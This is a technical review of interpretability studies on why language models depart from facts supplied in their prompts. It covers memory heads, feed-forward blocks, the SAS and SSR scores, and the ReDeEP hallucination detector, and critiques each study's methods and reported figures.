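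It is also odd that weakening the components most sensitive to the passage makes the model follow the passage better. These components may carry useful information from the passage but also push the model towards the learned answer, or the full-strength model may give too much weight to misleading sentences elsewhere in the passage. Finding out would require testing the heads and the blocks separately.

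### The case for attention heads

In the competing account, attention heads determine whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. A supplied fact can reach the last position only through attention, and attention often carries the learned answer there too. Feed-forward blocks may have retrieved "Paris" many layers earlier, but if a head determines whether "Paris" or "Rome" reaches the last position, changing that head should be enough to change the answer.

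Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, showed that this works with a single attention head. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for Poland's capital. They paired each of 248 countries with every other country's capital, producing 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model, gave the supplied city in 26% of cases and the learned one in 43%.

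The researchers calculated how much each head's output favoured the learned city over the supplied one. They used the term "memory heads" for heads that consistently favoured the learned city and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the supplied city. They then multiplied a head's value vectors by a number α, which scales the head's entire output by α.

With α = −0.7 for a memory head in layer 15, the model gave the supplied city in 86.2% of cases and the learned city in 4%. Before the change, the model followed the prompt less often when the country or the supplied city was common in its training data. Adjusting this one head removed that pattern. Among the unmodified models, larger ones also answered from memory more often, up to the largest Pythia model tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

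This effect on answers is much larger than any reported in the feed-forward experiments above, but a negative α reverses the head's output. If the head normally adds 3 points to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London", setting α to −0.7 makes it subtract 2.1 points instead. The total shift is 5.1 points, whereas removing the head would give a shift of only 3. The experiment therefore shows that the head can control the answer when its output is reversed, but its normal role may be smaller.

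Increasing learned answers was harder than increasing supplied ones. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of learned answers only from 43% to 50%. Strengthening an in-context head increased supplied answers by 12%, much less than reversing the memory head did. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough to bring back learned answers, because feed-forward blocks hold much of the relevant knowledge.

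The head was also specialised in geography. When the researchers applied the same setting to facts of many kinds, such as the maker of the Apple A5 chip, the model gave fewer supplied answers, fewer learned answers, and more answers that were neither. The head evidently does not control the choice between prompt and memory for all subjects. Other heads may do so for other subjects, but researchers would have to find them separately.

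Ortu and colleagues tested a wider range of facts and compared attention and feed-forward blocks directly. They used the logit lens on each block's output at the last position of their "Redefine" prompts and calculated

Δ = logit(supplied answer) − logit(learned answer)

A positive Δ means the block favours "Google" over "Apple" as the developer of the iPhone. In GPT-2 small, the attention blocks contributed more than the feed-forward blocks to the supplied answer's winning margin. The supplied answer began to lead clearly after the fifth of 12 layers.

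The most active heads all attended to the supplied answer, "Google", even those that favoured the learned answer, "Apple". The latter mainly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise the score of "Apple" directly. A head can therefore attend to a supplied fact and still lower its score.

This finding is the attention account's best explanation of overrides. The model can output the learned answer without any feed-forward block adding it at the last position, as long as that answer is already in second place and a head suppresses the supplied one. Ortu and colleagues substantially strengthened the learned answer by increasing a few heads' attention to the supplied word, so more attention to the prompt made the model follow it less. For these heads, a measure that treats attention to the passage as a sign of grounding would get the direction of the effect wrong.

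In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, including the larger role of attention blocks. They found much less specialised attention heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Heads may still decide the outcome in that model, but more of them probably contribute, in which case changing one or two would have less effect.

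Even in the older models, the attention account doesn't rule out an important role for feed-forward blocks. Yu and colleagues searched only among heads. Feed-forward blocks may have recalled "Warsaw" at "Poland" before the memory head carried it forward, and the layers above the head can respond to its output. Ortu and colleagues measured both attention and feed-forward blocks, but only what each wrote directly at the last position. That measurement attributes "Apple" to the head that delivers it, even if a feed-forward block at "iPhone" produced it.

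A fair test would vary both the memory head and the feed-forward blocks. Researchers could reverse the head while holding all later feed-forward outputs at their original values. If the answer still changed, the head's effect would not depend on those later blocks. Researchers could also replace the feed-forward outputs at "Poland" with those for another country while holding the head's attention weights fixed. If the model no longer answered "Warsaw", the feed-forward blocks would have supplied the answer that the head delivered.

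### Recall, uptake and binding compared

Farahani and Johansson changed attention and feed-forward outputs in Atlas where the supplied answer appears in the passage, while Ortu and colleagues measured these outputs in GPT-2 where the model produces its answer. These are different stages of the computation, so the larger role for feed-forward blocks in Atlas doesn't necessarily conflict with the larger role for attention in GPT-2.

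| Study and model | Component | Position | Layers | Recall or uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Glitch in the Matrix?*: GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B | Groups of activations, including feed-forward outputs | Whole columns at individual tokens | All layers together | Stronger recall is the likeliest reading of ungrounded answers |
| Wadhwa and colleagues: LLaMA-2-7B, Phi-2 | Feed-forward blocks | Last subject token in the question | No range singled out | Less recall |
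| Ghosh and colleagues: LLaMA-2-7B, Phi-2 | Activations, without a separate feed-forward result | Last subject token in the question | No range singled out | Less recall |
| Farahani and Johansson: Atlas | Feed-forward and attention blocks | Supplied answer in the passage | Mainly middle layers for feed-forward blocks | Uptake of the supplied answer |
| Li, Chen and colleagues: Qwen2, Gemma 2 | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Tokens of the response | Upper layers for heads, middle and upper for feed-forward blocks | Dependence on the passage, which may include uptake |
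| Yu and colleagues: Pythia-1.4B | One attention head | Last position | Layer 15 of 24 | Delivery of the learned answer |
| Ortu and colleagues: GPT-2 small | Attention and feed-forward blocks | Last position | Mainly after layer 5 of 12 | Copying and suppression of the supplied answer |

None of these experiments shows binding by feed-forward blocks. The Atlas experiment is the best evidence of uptake, but each of its template passages contained a single fact. Copying the feed-forward outputs for "Milan" could make the model answer "Milan" to any question about a capital. The effects at the subject and relation tokens are closer to evidence of binding, because they influence whether the model uses the passage for this question. But a simple match between the country in the question and the country in the passage could also produce these effects.

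Researchers could adapt the test with Ann and Bob to Atlas, using passages that give false capitals for both Sweden and Norway. Tokens in the encoder can attend in both directions, so information linking each country and its capital might be at the country's tokens as well as the city's. Researchers would therefore need to copy feed-forward outputs at both.

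## Measuring how closely an answer matches the supplied facts

Researchers can also compare the model's internal vectors for the answer with vectors for the supplied facts, which takes less compute than patching and does not require intervening in the model. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) in the May 2026 paper that attributes hallucination to feed-forward blocks. Wrong answers had lower scores, which they took as support for that explanation.

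*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the main experiment the previous December. The two papers share their data and most of their method but differ on one important result.

### Film facts as lines of text

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". MetaQA is a set of questions about a knowledge graph of films. Answering a one-hop question, such as "What genre is *Titanic*?", requires following one link in the graph. A two-hop question requires following two, for example from a film to its director and from the director to another film.

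For each question, Li and colleagues found the shortest paths in the graph between the question's subject and the correct answers. On one-hop questions, these paths typically contained two to four triples. The researchers added neighbouring triples until they had 20, wrote them as lines of text, and put them in the prompt before the question. They told the model, Llama-2-7B-chat from 2023, to return only the answers. Every prompt contained the facts needed to answer, so a failed search can't explain the errors.

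They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's. An answer counted as truthful if it matched exactly or had an F1 of at least 0.3, and as hallucinated otherwise. A wrong name can pass this threshold. If the correct director is James Cameron and the model answers "James Gray", P and R are both 0.5, so F1 is too, and the answer counts as truthful.

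The questions also differ from the tower example because the facts in the prompt describe real films. The model may have learned the same fact about a well-known film in training, so relying on stored knowledge would often produce the right answer.

### The Semantic Alignment Score

Let h_t be the model's hidden vector for answer token t, taken near the top of the stack. The 2026 paper specifies the second-to-last layer. For each fact i in a chosen set, the researchers ran the text of the triple through the same model and averaged the hidden vectors of its tokens, which gives a vector g_i. The cosine similarity of the two is

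cos(h_t, g_i) = h_t·g_i / (‖h_t‖ ‖g_i‖)

and the score for an answer of T tokens is

SAS = (1/T) Σ_t max_i cos(h_t, g_i)

Each answer token gets its best match among the facts, and SAS is the average of these matches. The researchers restrict the score to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and the Colosseum is in Madrid, and asks where the tower is. Let the fact about the tower have the vector (1, 0, 0) and the fact about the Colosseum (0, 1, 0). The third entry stands for anything that is in neither fact. Three possible one-token answers might then have these scores:

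| Answer | Hidden vector | Match with tower fact | Match with Colosseum fact | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (4, 3, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Madrid | (3, 4, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Paris | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For "Rome", the vector has length 5, so the match with the tower fact is 4/5. If an answer had two tokens with best matches of 0.8 and 0.5, its SAS would be 0.65.

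In this example the score is lower for "Paris", as intended, but the same for "Rome" and "Madrid". Because SAS takes the maximum, an answer can score well by resembling any of the facts, including one about a different landmark. SAS therefore doesn't measure binding. In MetaQA, a model that is asked who directed a film and names its leading actor could score well because of the triple about the cast.

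### Structural Shortcut Reliance

The second measure concerns attention. Li and colleagues called it Path Reliance Degree in 2025, and the 2026 paper renamed it Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR). Let S be the positions of all tokens that belong to shortest-path triples, and let α_S be the total weight that one head gives to those positions while the model writes an answer token. The weight on all other positions is α_S̄. Then

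SSR = average of (α_S − α_S̄)

over every layer, every head and every answer token. It runs from −1 to 1.

A head's weights add up to one, so α_S̄ = 1 − α_S and the formula simplifies to

SSR = 2 × (average α_S) − 1

The median SSR in the main experiment was 0.727, which implies that Llama 2 gave the path about 86% of its attention. That share is surprisingly large for an average over all heads and layers, because the prompt also contains the instructions, the question and usually 16 to 18 other facts.

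Li and colleagues treat a high SSR as a warning sign, arguing that a model may focus on a few prominent triples and neglect the rest of the evidence. On a one-hop question, however, the path is the fact that answers the question. A copying head has to attend to it, and the other triples are mostly irrelevant. The word "shortcut" fits better when a question takes several steps, but even then the path contains every step the model needs.

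The number of correct answers might also affect the measure. A question with four correct answers has at least four path triples, so more of the prompt belongs to S, which tends to raise SSR. Such questions may also be harder to answer in full. Comparing only questions with the same number of answers would remove this influence.

### Five thousand one-hop questions

Li and colleagues computed both measures for Llama 2's answers to 5,000 one-hop questions. Hallucinated answers had a lower average SAS and a slightly higher average SSR. T-tests, which compare the gap between two averages with the gap expected by chance, gave t = 10.96 for SAS (p ≈ 10⁻²⁷) and t = −3.31 for SSR (p ≈ 0.0009).

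With 5,000 answers, even a small difference can be highly statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more informative. The difference was 0.60 standard deviations for SAS, which the researchers call moderate, and 0.18 for SSR. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen truthful answer has a higher SAS than a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 66% of the time and a lower SSR about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

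Even 0.60 may be a little high. If the researchers used the usual formula, 0.60 and the t statistic together imply that around 7% of the answers were hallucinated. The rates they report for groups of answers imply about 11%, which would make the difference roughly 0.5 standard deviations.

SAS had a correlation of 0.15 with truthfulness, so it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the labels. SSR had a correlation of −0.047. Correlations of this kind can't be very high when hallucinations are rare, but these are still low. SAS and SSR had a correlation of −0.26 with each other.

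The researchers then divided the answers into four groups at the median of each measure. The 2026 paper repeats the analysis for two-hop questions and for questions about tables. The hallucination rates were:

| Group | One-hop | Two-hop | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SAS, low SSR | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High SAS, high SSR | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low SAS, low SSR | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
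| Low SAS, high SSR | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

On one-hop questions, low SAS was much more strongly associated with hallucination when SSR was also low. Among answers with low SSR, the hallucination rate was over four times as high for low SAS as for high SAS. Among answers with high SSR, the two rates were nearly the same, at 10.9% and 9.5%.

Li and colleagues suggest that in the worst group the model attended broadly but failed to integrate the supplied facts. A simpler possible explanation is that attention did not deliver the answer at all, since low SSR means less attention to the triples that contain it. The feed-forward blocks at the answer position would then have had little to integrate. Both explanations predict a low SAS and a high error rate, and neither measure can distinguish them.

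### Longer questions, tables and newer models

Two-hop questions differed in that SSR, the attention measure, separated truthful answers from hallucinated ones better than SAS did. SSR averaged 0.701 for truthful answers and 0.793 for hallucinated ones (t = −8.60), while SAS averaged 0.395 and 0.342 (t = 6.28).

Among the four groups, answers with high SAS and high SSR were wrong 36.4% of the time, about twice as often as answers with low SAS and low SSR (18.4%). The hallucination rate was higher with high SSR than with low SSR, by 22 percentage points when SAS was high and by 36 when it was low. It was also higher with low SAS than with high SAS, by 18 points when SSR was high and by fewer than four when it was low.

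For tables, the 2026 paper uses 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions and turns each cell into a triple of row, column and value. Truthful answers again had higher SAS (0.537 against 0.486) and lower SSR (0.493 against 0.563). But the model got more than 80% of the answers wrong in every group, and the error rates of the best and worst groups were less than seven points apart. Because the model fails so often, we can learn little from this result about why a capable model sometimes departs from the facts it was given.

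The 2026 paper concludes that grounding is the more consistent factor and that attention varies with the task. In all three datasets, the group with high SAS and low SSR had the fewest hallucinations, and a group with low SAS had the most. The table supports the conclusion slightly more strongly when answers are compared within groups. Low SAS went with more errors in all six comparisons within an SSR group, while high SSR went with more errors in only four of the six comparisons within a SAS group.

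In these data, the SAS effect is stable in direction but not in size, and SSR had the larger effect on two-hop questions. The paper also describes weak grounding as necessary but not sufficient for severe hallucination, which is hard to reconcile with a group of high-SAS answers of which more than a third were wrong.

Hallucinated answers also had higher SSR and lower SAS in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which are newer than Llama 2 (p < 0.001 for both models). The paper gives no averages or effect sizes for these models, so readers can't compare the size of the gaps with those in Llama 2.

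On three-hop MetaQA questions, SSR averaged 0.734 for hallucinated answers and 0.642 for truthful ones. On ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions need up to four steps, the averages were 0.595 and 0.523. SAS was lower for hallucinated answers in both sets, again with p below 0.001. The group with low SAS and low SSR had the most errors on one-hop and three-hop questions, but not on two-hop questions.

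The researchers ran two further checks on how they had set up the measures. In the first, they shuffled the facts that were not on the path and kept the path triples in place. The correlation between SSR before and after shuffling was 0.881. In the second, they changed which facts counted as support and tested how well SSR separated truthful from hallucinated answers.

The second result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen truthful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. SSR averaged 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so it was consistently weak. Both checks recompute SSR, so they don't show whether SAS would change with a different layer, a different way of averaging the fact vectors or a different set of facts, even though the claim about feed-forward blocks depends on SAS.

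### Attention and feed-forward outputs in one vector

SAS comes from a late residual-stream vector, to which attention and feed-forward blocks have both added. Ignoring the rescaling steps, and writing x_0 for the token's original vector and A_l and F_l for the outputs of the two blocks in layer l, the vector is

h = x_0 + Σ_l A_l + Σ_l F_l

The top half of the cosine formula splits in the same way:

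h·g = x_0·g + Σ_l A_l·g + Σ_l F_l·g

Suppose g has length 1 and h has length 10. In a truthful answer, the attention outputs contribute 5 to the dot product, the feed-forward outputs contribute 1, and x_0 contributes nothing, so the cosine is 6/10, or 0.6. In a hallucinated answer where h has the same length, the attention outputs contribute only 2 and the other contributions are unchanged, so the cosine falls to 0.3.

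The reverse could also happen, with attention contributing steadily and the feed-forward blocks contributing less. SAS could be low in either case. The 2026 paper connects SAS to feed-forward blocks based on the roles earlier research assigned to each component, but its own measurement doesn't separate the two. The Parametric Knowledge Score, by contrast, is measured one feed-forward block at a time.

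Researchers could calculate the two sums separately for the same answers. The claim would have much better support if the feed-forward sum were lower in hallucinated answers and the attention sum were about the same. This would still not be decisive, because a feed-forward block may write less about a supplied fact when less information about that fact reaches it.

SSR is also a poor proxy for attention as a whole. It averages over every head, although Wu and colleagues found that models rely on a small group of retrieval heads for copying. If 5% of heads moved all their attention from the path to other tokens, SSR would fall by only 0.10, but the model might no longer be able to copy the supplied answer. SSR also counts attention from heads that suppress the supplied answer, like those Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

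### How the correct answer enters the score

The set of facts used for SAS starts from the shortest paths to the correct answer. Li and colleagues then ranked neighbouring triples, giving each one three points for touching an entity on the path, two for touching the question's subject and two for touching a correct answer.

Their example is a question about the genre of *Titanic*, and the correct answer is romance. They give five points to the triple linking *Titanic* with its director, James Cameron, and none to the triple about Cameron's nationality. A triple linking romance with *The Notebook* gets two points, although the stated rule would give it five because romance is both the answer and on the path. Either score ranks it above the triple about Cameron's nationality.

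The 2026 paper describes a similar set. It contains the path triples and neighbours with selected relations, such as director and genre. It is limited to three neighbours per entity and 20 triples in total. On a one-hop question, every triple therefore mentions the question's subject or a correct answer.

This gives correct answers an advantage unrelated to how the model processed the prompt. "Romance" appears in at least one triple in the set, perhaps several, while "comedy" may appear in none. A late hidden vector for "romance" will probably resemble the vector for a triple containing that word more than a hidden vector for "comedy" would. Wrong answers would then tend to have lower SAS simply because they are different words from the right ones.

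Researchers could test this by making the model give a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. They would add "comedy" to the prompt as the start of its reply, then compute SAS from the hidden vector for that word. If the score fell as far as it does for the model's own mistakes, the low SAS would reflect the chosen word. If it fell much further for the model's own mistakes, that would be evidence of a difference in processing.

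A second test could bring in stored knowledge, which SAS leaves out. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as possible drift towards what the model learned in training, but they compare the answer only with the supplied facts. They never compare it with a stored answer. Suppose the prompt falsely states that *Titanic* is a comedy. One could then measure

cos(h, g_comedy) − cos(h, g_romance)

where the two fact vectors differ only in the genre. A negative value would mean that the model's vector for its answer is closer to the stored fact than to the supplied one. A low SAS without this comparison could equally come from an override, a guess or a misread line.

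The two papers also describe the strength of their evidence differently. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that one-hop questions let them establish "clear causal relationships between internal mechanisms and hallucinations". But they did not intervene on the model, and simple questions cannot replace an intervention. The 2026 paper more accurately calls its analysis observational and says that intervention studies could clarify the findings. The score doesn't show whether a weak match comes before the wrong answer or follows from it.

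### The detector

Both papers use the two signals to detect hallucinated answers. Li and colleagues sampled 37,500 questions from MetaQA's training set, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. They generated answers with Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict which were hallucinated. In 2025 they tested the detector on MetaQA's separate test set of 9,947 questions.

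The 2025 detector also used six features of the answer's text:

- its length
- how repetitive it was
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that were unique
- whether it had the "ans:" prefix that the prompt asked for
- its numbers of commas and question marks

These features require no access to the model's internal vectors. The papers report the following AUCs for different combinations of features:

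| Paper and features, as labelled | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: SSR alone (then called PRD) | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| 2025: SAS alone | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| 2025: SSR and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| 2025: SSR, SAS and text features | 0.833 | 0.851 |
| 2026: SSR and SAS | 0.833 | 0.851 |

The last two rows match to all four printed decimal places, as do the recall figures, 0.5223 for Llama and 0.5300 for Qwen. Yet the 2025 paper reports these results for the two signals plus the text features, while the 2026 paper reports them for the two signals alone. The 2026 comparison does not include the lower figures of 0.657 and 0.673.

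The labels already conflict within the 2025 paper. Its main comparison with other detectors gives AUCs of 0.834 and 0.853 under the label "PRD + SAS", but its breakdown by feature gives the much lower figures for that pair. A checklist published with the 2026 paper supports the later label. In it, Li and colleagues say they trained the classifier with standard settings and did not tune them, because performance was "driven by the proposed signals".

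The 2026 paper links to public code, so an independent group could train the detector with and without the text features to check which label is right. Until then, the figures of 0.83 and 0.85 are not reliable evidence that SSR and SAS detect hallucinations well on their own.

The difference affects how the detector compares with other methods. For Llama 2, the best alternative was embedding divergence, which uses a separate small language model to measure how far an answer's meaning is from that of a reference text. Its AUC was 0.691, compared with 0.657 for the two signals alone in the 2025 breakdown. For Qwen, the two signals clearly outperformed the best alternative, with an AUC of 0.673 against 0.504.

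If the 2025 labels are correct, most of the improvement over guessing appeared only when the text features were added. The 2025 breakdown doesn't test those features by themselves, but they could be quite effective. Li and colleagues say they labeled the detector's training data by exact matching, and a count of commas may indicate how many answers the model listed, which affects how easily the list matches the reference exactly.

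At its chosen threshold, the full detector caught 52% of Llama's hallucinations, and 56% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. For Qwen, the figures were 55% and 40%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model, caught 93% of Llama's hallucinations, but only 15% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

SSR and SAS both depend on the shortest path to the correct answer, which limits the practical use of all these results. Li and colleagues describe the detector as working "without requiring any labeled answers", but their method needs the correct answer to choose the path and the surrounding facts. Someone using it on a new question wouldn't have that answer. They could build the path to the model's own answer instead, but then a wrong answer that appears in the graph would also have a path and might score well.

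The comparison with other detectors may be uneven for the same reason. The main text of the 2025 paper describes embedding divergence and two similar methods as comparing the model's answer with the correct one, but the appendix describes them as comparing it with the question. If the appendix is right, the two signals used information about the correct answer that these three methods did not.

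## Late feed-forward layers and the return of stored knowledge

Two years before Li and colleagues published SAS, Sun and colleagues scored feed-forward blocks separately in *ReDeEP* and also intervened on the model. They argue that late blocks add too much stored knowledge while the model fails to use what its copying heads retrieve from the prompt.

Most of the analysis used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 32-layer model, and RAGTruth, a collection of answers to questions, news summaries and texts written from structured data. Human annotators had marked the responses that contained hallucinations. Sun and colleagues assume the retrieved text is correct and count a response as hallucinated if it contradicts that text or adds something the text doesn't support.

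Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, call a claim that contradicts the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. Stored knowledge can override the text only if the two contradict each other. If a passage about the Eiffel Tower doesn't mention its height and the model adds it from stored knowledge, the model hasn't overridden anything in the passage.

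### The two scores

The External Context Score (ECS) compares an answer with the text that an attention head reads. For each head and each answer token, take the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most weight. Let e be the average of their final-layer vectors, and h the final-layer vector at the answer token. Then

ECS = e·h / (‖e‖ ‖h‖)

The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) uses the logit lens to read the residual stream just before and just after a feed-forward block. With x_mid and x_new for these two vectors,

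PKS = JSD(softmax(LogitLens(x_mid)), softmax(LogitLens(x_new)))

To score a whole response, Sun and colleagues average each score over the response's tokens. PKS therefore doesn't directly measure recall at "Tower" in the question, even though feed-forward blocks were most important at the subject in causal tracing.

### Truthful and hallucinated answers compared

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average ECS for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, and the size of the difference had a correlation of 0.41 with a head's copying score.

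The 1,006 heads do not provide independent evidence, because every head's score uses the same vector h, and e is always an average of vectors from the same passage. If the final vectors of hallucinated answers are less similar to the passage, nearly every head will have a lower score, wherever it attends. Recomputing ECS with a random 10% of passage tokens would show how much of the difference depends on attention.

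In the later layers, PKS was higher for hallucinated responses and correlated positively with hallucination. Sun and colleagues named the late blocks with the strongest correlations "Knowledge FFNs". They interpret this to mean that these blocks add too much stored knowledge.

A further comparison fits this interpretation less well. Sun and colleagues picked out truthful responses to questions that the model could also answer correctly without the passage, with GPT-4o as the judge. The weights therefore held relevant knowledge, yet the Knowledge FFNs had lower PKS than in hallucinated responses. They take this as further evidence that too much stored knowledge does harm.

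Another explanation is that the passage and the weights supported the same answer. The model's prediction would then have settled before the late layers, leaving the late blocks little to change. If so, a high PKS may mean that the prediction was still unsettled in the late layers, whether the final answer came from the passage or the weights.

### Attention on the right passage in 77.5% of cases

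A head can have a low ECS because it attends to the wrong text, or because the model loses the information after the head attends to the right text. To find out which is more common, Sun and colleagues examined hallucinated responses from Llama-2-7B. They split each retrieved document into spans and found the one that received the most attention, on average, while the model wrote the hallucinated words. They then asked GPT-4o whether that span could be evidence of a conflict with the response.

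GPT-4o answered yes in 77.5% of cases. In the tower example, a yes would mean the model attended most to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" while writing "Paris". The researchers conclude that the model more often loses the supplied information during generation than fails to find it.

This is evidence against the idea that hallucinating models simply don't attend to the passage. But Sun and colleagues give no comparable figure for truthful responses or for randomly chosen spans, so we can't tell how unusual 77.5% is. They also told GPT-4o in the prompt where the conflict was and why it counted as one, which may have made it more likely to answer "yes".

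The result doesn't show that feed-forward blocks caused the loss, either. Sun and colleagues suggest the cause may be attention heads that suppress the supplied answer, like those Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

### The size of a change and its direction

Suppose that before a late feed-forward block, the logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of 0.6, "Paris" 0.3 and all other words together 0.1. After the block, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If we treat the other words as a single outcome, the average of the two distributions is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and

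PKS = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.051 nats

Both halves of the divergence have this value, so their average does too. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and the highest possible score in nats is about 0.69. The table compares this block with two others.

| Effect of the block | Rome/Paris/other before | Rome/Paris/other after | PKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" overtakes "Rome" | 0.60/0.30/0.10 | 0.30/0.60/0.10 | 0.051 |
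| "Rome" overtakes "Paris" | 0.30/0.60/0.10 | 0.60/0.30/0.10 | 0.051 |
| "Rome" extends its lead | 0.60/0.30/0.10 | 0.87/0.08/0.05 | 0.051 |

PKS can't show whether a block overrides the prompt, corrects an override, or strengthens an answer that is already right. A late block could also score highly by determining the wording, such as whether the next word is "Rome" or "the".

The logit difference that Ortu and colleagues used, here "Rome" minus "Paris", would at least show the direction of each block's effect. The three blocks in the table would change it by about −1.4, +1.4 and +1.7. To use this measure, researchers would have to know the stored answer, which they could get by asking the model the question without the passage.

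Even this measure would not show where the change came from. If the prompt also contains the sentence "The Louvre is in Paris", the block may raise the score of "Paris" because attention brought that word from the wrong sentence. The error would then be a failure of binding rather than a return to stored knowledge.

### Amplifying five blocks tenfold

To test whether the late blocks have a causal effect, Sun and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the five feed-forward blocks most closely related to hallucination by ten. As a control, they did the same to the nearest blocks in adjacent layers. They then measured the change in the negative log-likelihood of truthful responses, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Amplifying the selected blocks had a significantly larger effect than amplifying the control blocks.

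In a parallel test, replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise again had a larger effect than doing the same to other heads in the same layers.

The feed-forward test shows that the model is sensitive to a very large change in these blocks, but it is weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations at their normal strength. A drop in the probability of truthful text also doesn't imply that the stored answer became more probable, because the lost probability could go to any other words.

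Amplifying a block tenfold can do damage even if it writes nothing about either city. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 before the last block, which writes a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. This vector adds nothing directly to either word's logit, and with the block included, "Rome" leads "Paris" by 3 logits at the output. The stream's total length is then √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. Amplifying the block raises this to √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6.

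The model rescales this vector to a fixed size before converting it into words, so everything else in the stream shrinks to about a third. The correct answer, "Rome", sees its lead over "Paris" fall from 3 logits to about 1, and its odds fall from 20 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, even though the block did not favour "Paris".

The control blocks deal with this problem only if they normally write vectors of similar length. In the same example, amplifying a neighbouring block that writes a vector of length 1 would reduce the lead only to about 2.1. The larger effect of the selected block would then reflect the size of its output. A better control would add a random vector of the same length as the amplified output at the same layer.

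### Detecting hallucinations in three Llama models

The ReDeEP detector gives a response a higher score when PKS is high and ECS is low:

score = Σ PKS − β Σ ECS

The sums cover the selected feed-forward blocks and copying heads, and β sets the weight of ECS. One version scores individual tokens. The other scores chunks of text and uses a separate language model to compare each chunk of the response with the chunk of the passage that received the most attention. Sun and colleagues reported these AUCs on RAGTruth:

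| Model and version | PKS alone | ECS alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, tokens | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-7B, chunks | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-13B, tokens | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-2-13B, chunks | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3-8B, tokens | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B, chunks | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |

ECS was the better single score in every row. In the token version, adding PKS to it raised the AUC by less than 0.02. The gain was larger in the chunk version, reaching 0.10 for Llama-2-13B. On Dolly (AC), a smaller dataset whose passages are accurate, PKS was the better single score in three of six comparisons. For Llama-3-8B with chunks, PKS alone reached 0.733 on this dataset, and adding ECS raised this only to 0.735.

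The number of selected feed-forward blocks also varied widely. For the token version on RAGTruth, tuning on a validation set selected 10 of the 32 blocks in Llama-2-7B, 17 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B and 30 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. With 30 of 32 blocks, the Llama-3-8B detector is not measuring something specific to the late layers. The chunk version used only three to five blocks per model.

### Hallucination rates by task

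Llama-2 models hallucinate at very different rates on RAGTruth's three tasks. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its texts written from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. For Llama-2-13B, the rates were 95%, 40% and 31%.

A detector could exploit these differences without using how the model processed the passage. If each task had the same number of responses, ranking them by task alone would give an AUC of about 0.69 for Llama-2-7B and 0.79 for Llama-2-13B. The naive classifier in the same paper reached similar values, 0.712 and 0.809, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for the better version of ReDeEP. The naive classifier's scores correlated more strongly with the hallucination labels than ReDeEP's did, at 0.449 against 0.420 for the 7B model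 and 0.653 against 0.557 for the 13B model.

The same problem affects the comparison behind the Knowledge FFNs, because Sun and colleagues pooled the tasks when they compared truthful and hallucinated responses. The hallucinated group therefore contained a larger share of responses written from structured data. Turning a table of restaurant details into prose may require late blocks to change the predicted words more than summarising an article does. PKS would then be higher in the hallucinated group even if it were the same for truthful and hallucinated responses within each task. Comparing responses within a single task would test this.

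### AARF

Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF) applies the account while the model is writing. It calculates the hallucination score at each token. If the score exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by a number above one and those of the Knowledge FFNs by a number below one. Sun and colleagues used 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly (AC).

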